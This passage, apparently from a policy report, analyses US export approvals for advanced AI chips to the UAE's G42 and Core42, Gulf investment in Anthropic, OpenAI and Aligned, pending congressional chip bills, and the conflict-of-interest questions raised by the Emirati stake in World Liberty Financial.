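The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. BIS expects both to have become "U.S. companies" by then, and otherwise they must apply again. As Morgan Lewis notes, the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean registering in the United States, moving the headquarters there or selling most of the shares to Americans. The binding text does not mention the change of nationality and ends the approval automatically unless BIS gives notice. BIS could therefore extend the approval without a sale, or let it lapse even if a sale takes place.

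The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Just Security cites a reported promise by Emirati officials that Americans would own most of the company. Bloomberg reported on ownership talks in September, according to The Next Web, which adds that G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, and that they have influence but have never had control. None of these reports describes a completed sale.

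Selling a majority of G42 to Americans would give US authorities more power over its owners and records. The sale would change less if Sheikh Tahnoon remained chairman and kept the right to appoint managers, and the servers would stay in Abu Dhabi either way. It would also give Americans an indirect stake in MGX, since G42 probably owns half of it.

### What the United States gains

Supporters of the exchange argue first that the United States needs the Gulf's energy and money. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises the technology company Cisco, asked how the United States could win in AI without partners who have capital and ready energy and will match their spending at home "dollar for dollar". Cisco stands to profit as a partner in both AIP and the Abu Dhabi campus, but the need for power and capital is real. The Gulf's speed advantage is smaller than its reputation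 suggests. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, compared with two years in the United States.

The exchange may also keep the region from relying on Chinese technology. Nvidia, Oracle and other opponents of the diffusion rule argued that buyers facing American limits would turn to Huawei. US officials replied in January 2025 that China could not yet export many AI chips because it could not meet its own demand, and Winter-Levy found no sign that Huawei had equipped data centres abroad with its advanced chips. If that was still true in May 2025, Washington could have demanded major concessions in return for access, though the case for offering generous terms grows stronger as Chinese production improves.

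BIS gave the UAE's support in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, as one reason for the July rule, and described the country's role as key. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. Rewarding a partner that took risks is normal diplomacy, but it does not show that the partner will protect chips. Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return for the upgrade. Its analysis also mentions the Trump family's financial ties to Tahnoon, which raise a separate question about motive.

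Emirati officials can point to some earlier commitments. The UAE joined a US-led declaration on secure technology supply chains in January 2026, and G42 is testing a system that uses cryptography to track the work done on its chips and show US partners who is using them. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism of the July rule "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The tracking system could be valuable because it addresses remote use, but it is a voluntary pilot that G42 could presumably end. The New Lines Institute (2026) supports cooperation but wants formal rules that respond to how often chips are diverted and when. Making the tracking a condition of licence-free access would be a step towards such rules.

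### The risks of building in the Gulf

The main objection is that the campus moves frontier compute offshore. If advanced AI determines military and economic strength, Washington will want the largest clusters to be in places that it or its closest allies physically control. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government controls the land, the power supply and the police. It could press an operator for access, or threaten to cut the electricity in a dispute.

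American operators reduce this danger but do not remove it. A stronger counterargument is that the campus is small relative to American needs. MGX's chief executive told the Financial Times that he estimates the United States needs about 10 gigawatts of new capacity a year, which would make the entire Abu Dhabi campus equal to about six months of American construction. One large site could still matter for training a frontier model, especially if G42 controlled it. The draft that Reuters described limited G42 to a fifth of the chips, but the July rule contains no such limit.

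The matching investment is supposed to answer this objection, but it does so only if Emirati money adds data centres that others would not have built. Buying existing ones does not offset new capacity in Abu Dhabi. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, warns that without good governance and continued leverage, the Gulf partnerships could become American-led "in name only". Washington used its leverage in 2025 by holding back chips while the Commerce Department pressed for investment. It gave up much of that leverage in July 2026, though the April deadline restores some over G42.

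Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war, and Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July, according to Just Security. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Stargate UAE in a video. Satellite images suggested that construction there was continuing, but Just Security calculated that even a six-month delay, 10% higher building costs and modest war insurance would probably push returns below those in the United States.

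Cloud companies can spread their work across regions and will avoid the campus if the risk is too high. A government that relies on the campus for strategic reasons has less freedom to leave and might have to help defend it. The war also gives Emirati investors a reason to put more money into American data centres such as Aligned's, which are not under threat from missiles. Emirati investment in the United States could therefore grow faster than the campus.

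Other countries may also get the UAE's terms. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment, and Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to serve as a template. Computing power in the region could then grow far beyond what one campus provides.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon take back some control over chip exports. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared them. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the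 three measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Of the three measures, the Chip Security Act matters most for Abu Dhabi. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. It would thus require some of what G42 now offers voluntarily. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and has little bearing on the UAE.

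The AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chip sales. If that power extends to the UAE, it could apply to MGX, which needs licences, but not to G42 while its exemption lasts. Nvidia has announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for US government audits.

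## Whether Gulf money buys influence over frontier compute or US policy

Export controls limit where chips may go, but they do not stop an investor from gaining influence over an American AI company or access to policymakers in Washington.

Critics of Gulf money make three claims about influence, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The first is that Gulf investors can sway the companies that develop AI or own its data centres. The second is that Gulf governments can sway US policy because the US and the Gulf have come to depend on each other. The third and most serious is that Emirati officials obtained favourable decisions by enriching the families of US officials.

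### How an investor could sway an AI company

The argument that Gulf money buys influence over AI companies has four premises: the companies need more capital than other investors will supply, Gulf funds would be hard to replace, the funds can withhold money or attach terms to it, and the companies change their behaviour to keep the money coming.

Anthropic and OpenAI need large amounts of capital. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in a round it announced by June. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was seeking more by autumn.

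How hard Gulf money is to replace depends on the round. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority took part in Anthropic's $65 billion round, but Anthropic could probably have managed without them. Zawya lists ten lead and co-lead investors in the round, none from the Gulf, and big cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of it, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. Gulf money also seems replaceable in OpenAI's March round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) names MGX as one of five co-leads for the last $10 billion of a total above $120 billion.

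OpenAI had less choice in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, reported that UAE funds might together supply up to $10 billion of a $30 billion round. OpenAI had set its own valuation, about $1.4 trillion before the new money, instead of negotiating it with a lead investor. It had also postponed its public offering until 2027 at the earliest, so it still depended on private investors.

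OpenAI closed the first $11 billion in early November at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, with the Emirati group MGX and the Japanese investor SoftBank taking part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Now Finance's *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* (2026) reported that MGX was the largest investor in the round and had promised several billion dollars, while SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing a few hundred million. OpenAI had by then cut its target to $20 billion at most. MGX's money would have been difficult to replace in this round.

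Investors had become more cautious about AI companies in general, so the lower price is not a sign of special Emirati leverage. The money was accompanied by agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies, as Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an energy plan alongside senior Emirati officials.

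An investor that is also a major customer can ask for more than a financial return, such as early access to new models or engineers on site. But an oil producer would be an obvious customer for an AI company even if it had not invested. The reported agreements cover energy, investment and public services, and do not mention any say over what OpenAI trains or who uses its American computing power. A $10 billion stake would not give Abu Dhabi that say either, since it is less than 1% of a company worth $1.25 trillion.

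### Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money

Anthropic is a good test case because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the danger before the company took the money. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Anthropic declined Saudi investment on national security grounds in 2024. An Emirati firm still became a shareholder that year by buying from the estate of the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, which had held about 8% of Anthropic. That purchase brought Anthropic no cash, so it did not make the company dependent on Gulf money.

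In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He admitted that the decision would enrich dictators. The Decoder reported that he also called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on.

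Amodei's safeguard was to keep the investment "purely financial". A passive shareholder receives a share of the company's value and perhaps some financial information, while a government that hosts a data centre has physical power over the machines. Anthropic could therefore sell shares to investors in Abu Dhabi and still oppose training its models there.

Amodei doubted that this line would be easy to hold. Investors who might join future rounds gain "some soft power", he wrote, and the largest sums might be hard to get without further concessions. Investors can have this kind of influence without a board seat or contract term if the company expects to need money again. He also described a race to the bottom in which companies gain by moving closer to Gulf governments and any single company is at a disadvantage if it stays out.

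Anthropic has since gone back to the same investors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic named the Qatari fund a "significant" investor in September 2025. The fund invested again in each of the next two rounds. EnterpriseAM reported that MGX was one of several co-leads in February 2026. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX then joined the $65 billion round.

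These stakes give little formal power. At the $965 billion valuation of the latest round, each $1 billion bought about a tenth of one percent of Anthropic, and Amazon and Google have far more money at stake than any Gulf fund is known to have. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial interest in the company, has the right to elect a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trust can prevent investors from taking over the board, but Anthropic still needs them for another funding round.

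Journalists have looked for signs that the money changed Anthropic's conduct. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, a June article in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) accused the company of a double standard. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI. The paper focused on China and did not mention that Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. Anthropic declined to comment and MGX did not respond. Biddle acknowledges that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited.

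The omission is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of influence. Anthropic criticised China before it had Gulf investors, and a paper about competition with China would naturally concentrate on China. Still, soft power would most likely take the form of silence, which outsiders cannot easily distinguish from a lack of interest. A decision to train models in the Gulf would be much clearer evidence. The July 2026 list of companies that can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence includes OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic. This is consistent with Anthropic having kept to its distinction, although it rents much of its computing power from cloud companies on the list.

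Investors also disagree among themselves, which gives management more room to follow its own view. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's backers were divided over the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which made a deal with OpenAI instead.

MGX's investment in three rival AI developers may matter more than the size of any one stake. It can offer its next investment to whichever developer gives it the best terms, and it may learn confidential plans from all of them. Limits on the information each developer shares with MGX would help protect those plans, but the developers would still have to compete for its money.

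### What Aligned's owners control

The owners of Aligned, a data-centre company, can decide where it builds, which tenants it accepts, what rent it charges and how fast it expands. The tenants still control the chips, models and data.

The owners have the most influence before a tenant signs a lease. When space is scarce, they could delay one AI company by offering the next building to a competitor. MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which gives it a reason to prefer them to a company such as Google, in which it is not known to have a comparable stake. Once a lease begins, the contract protects the tenant, and the owners regain leverage only when the tenant wants to renew or expand.

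MGX cannot exploit this freely, because its partners in the consortium would lose money if they turned away a good tenant to benefit MGX's other holdings. A rejected tenant could also go elsewhere. Aligned's operating and planned capacity together equal less than eight months of the construction that MGX's chief executive thinks the United States needs. The concern would become more serious if MGX gained control of several large data-centre companies.

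A hostile owner might try to cut off a tenant's power during a political dispute. The usual reply, which is convincing as far as physical control goes, is that assets on American soil instead give Washington leverage over the investor. The buildings cannot be moved, US courts can enforce the leases, and the president can freeze foreign-owned property in a national emergency.

Washington's power to freeze a foreign-owned company is a weak defense against the soft power that Amodei described. The government would be unlikely to freeze a $40 billion company because its owner declined to join another company's next funding round. Doing so would also frighten other foreign investors, whose money the United States wants.

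### AI investment as insurance

Gulf governments may want more from Washington than from the companies. Semafor described Gulf states as betting that the United States will back their security if they become critical partners to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Companies with money and buildings in the Gulf would press Washington to defend the region, and Washington would hesitate to offend a major source of capital.

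American executives speak up for the Gulf. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the technology leaders who joined President Trump's Gulf tour to unofficial diplomats. Altman, whose Stargate project already had MGX's backing, dismissed worries about exporting AI to the region as naive. But OpenAI also stood to gain customers and computing power there, so his opinion may have had nothing to do with MGX's investment.

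Before the war with Iran, Semafor considered the insurance argument untested. Qatar had obtained a non-binding US security guarantee and Saudi Arabia had obtained a defence agreement, but Semafor thought these probably resulted more from ordinary diplomatic lobbying than from investment pledges.

During the war, the presence of American technology companies did not deter Iran from striking data centres in the Gulf. But insurance covers losses rather than preventing them, so the US response to the strikes is a better test of the argument. It is impossible to say how much protection, if any, the investments added, because the United States was already fighting Iran and had bases and oil interests in the Gulf long before AI.

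The UAE's clearest reward was the July 2026 rule on chips, which BIS justified partly by Emirati support in the war. This is the reverse of the insurance argument, which holds that investing in AI will bring military help. RUSI's commentary had concluded a year earlier that access to American technology depended on strategic loyalty and often on the ability to pay, and the July rule supports the point about loyalty.

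Sheikh Tahnoon's investments may still have helped him approach the White House directly after the war began, but his post as national security adviser would explain it just as well.

### World Liberty Financial and the Binance payment

The claim about payments to officials' families concerns World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that Donald Trump and his sons launched in September 2024. Its other founders were Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee set out the case in a staff report. It is partisan and draws largely on press accounts, especially from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, so it adds little independent confirmation of their reporting.

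Aryam Investment 1, a company associated with Tahnoon, secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Witkoff had met Tahnoon on a trip to the UAE, and two Aryam companies appeared in Delaware and Abu Dhabi about a week later. After the investment, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake in January 2026.

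The second transaction involved MGX's $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, which was disclosed in March 2025. In May, World Liberty announced that MGX would pay with USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar).

A stablecoin issuer takes in a dollar for each token, invests the money and keeps the interest. Bloomberg calculated that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, and that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it. The income lasts only while holders keep their tokens, and Binance still held more than $2 billion of the tokens in July 2025.

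Senate Banking Democrats also say the payment raised World Liberty's market value from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion. The increase nearly equals the $2 billion of new tokens, so the figure appears to measure USD1 in circulation rather than a gain to the owners. The Trump family benefits instead from the interest and the publicity. MGX had its own reasons to invest in Binance, but it could have paid in another currency.

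### The ten policy actions

Senate Banking Democrats list ten actions that benefited the UAE after the World Liberty investment. The table gives another possible explanation for each.

| Date | Action | Main beneficiary | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | CFIUS clears G42's stake in Cerebras | G42 | CFIUS may have found the risk tolerable |
| 8 May 2025 | Treasury announces a fast track for known investors | Investors from many countries | A presidential memorandum had ordered it in February |
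| 13 May 2025 | Commerce withdraws the AI diffusion rule | Chip sellers and all capped countries | Nvidia, Oracle and others opposed the rule |
| 13 May 2025 | State Department approves a $1.4 billion arms sale | UAE | Saudi Arabia received a far larger package that month |
| 14 May 2025 | The two governments reach a preliminary deal on 500,000 chips a year | UAE and US cloud companies | Washington wanted Emirati investment in return |
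| 29 May 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission drops its suit against Binance | Binance | The regulator had already ended most of its crypto cases |
| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Zhao and Binance | Binance had itself helped World Liberty |
| 19 November 2025 | Commerce approves 35,000 chips for G42 | G42 | The Saudi company Humain also received an approval |
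| 22 January 2026 | MGX takes 15% of TikTok's US business | MGX | Congress had required a sale, and other investors joined |
| 23 February 2026 | G42 announces a role in a State Department supply-chain programme | G42 | The UAE had already joined the programme |

Six of the ten items specifically favour the UAE or a company that Tahnoon chairs. The fast track and the withdrawal of the diffusion rule are general measures, so they would be an inefficient way to repay one investor. The last item is a company's announcement, and the Democrats do not identify a US decision behind it.

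The two Binance items are weak support for the argument about the UAE. The Democrats' summary refers to "overturned convictions" for UAE-based crypto companies, but one item is a dropped civil suit and the other is a pardon for one man. Binance appears to have settled on a UAE headquarters only in December 2025, after the suit was dropped and the pardon granted. MGX did gain as a shareholder in Binance, but Binance had a more direct link to the Trump family because it wrote the basic code for USD1 and held most of the tokens. The pardon raises a question about Binance's own dealings with World Liberty, regardless of what the UAE wanted.

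The Democrats allege no Saudi payment to World Liberty, yet RUSI reported that Saudi Arabia obtained a $142 billion arms package and major chip deals during Trump's May 2025 tour. The Trump administration was evidently willing to sell arms and AI technology to rich Gulf partners without a stake in the president's family company. Such a stake may still have helped the UAE get better terms, because Saudi Arabia did not get the export status that the UAE received in July 2026, though the war may explain the difference.

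The chip agreements remain the most troubling case. Tahnoon had sought chips from the Biden administration, which was wary of the risk from China. Under Trump, he obtained them for a company he chairs, after secretly buying nearly half of another company that enriched the families of the president and his Middle East envoy. This is a serious conflict of interest even if nobody traded the chips for the investment, and the secrecy kept Congress from weighing it when the administration agreed to the chip deal.

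Proving an actual exchange would require stronger evidence, such as messages between the parties, testimony, or proof that officials overrode their own security advice because of the investment. The Democrats produce no such evidence, and their summary alleges only a possible "pay to play" scheme. They also include no response from the White House, World Liberty or MGX. As the committee's minority, they cannot subpoena witnesses or bank records on their own.
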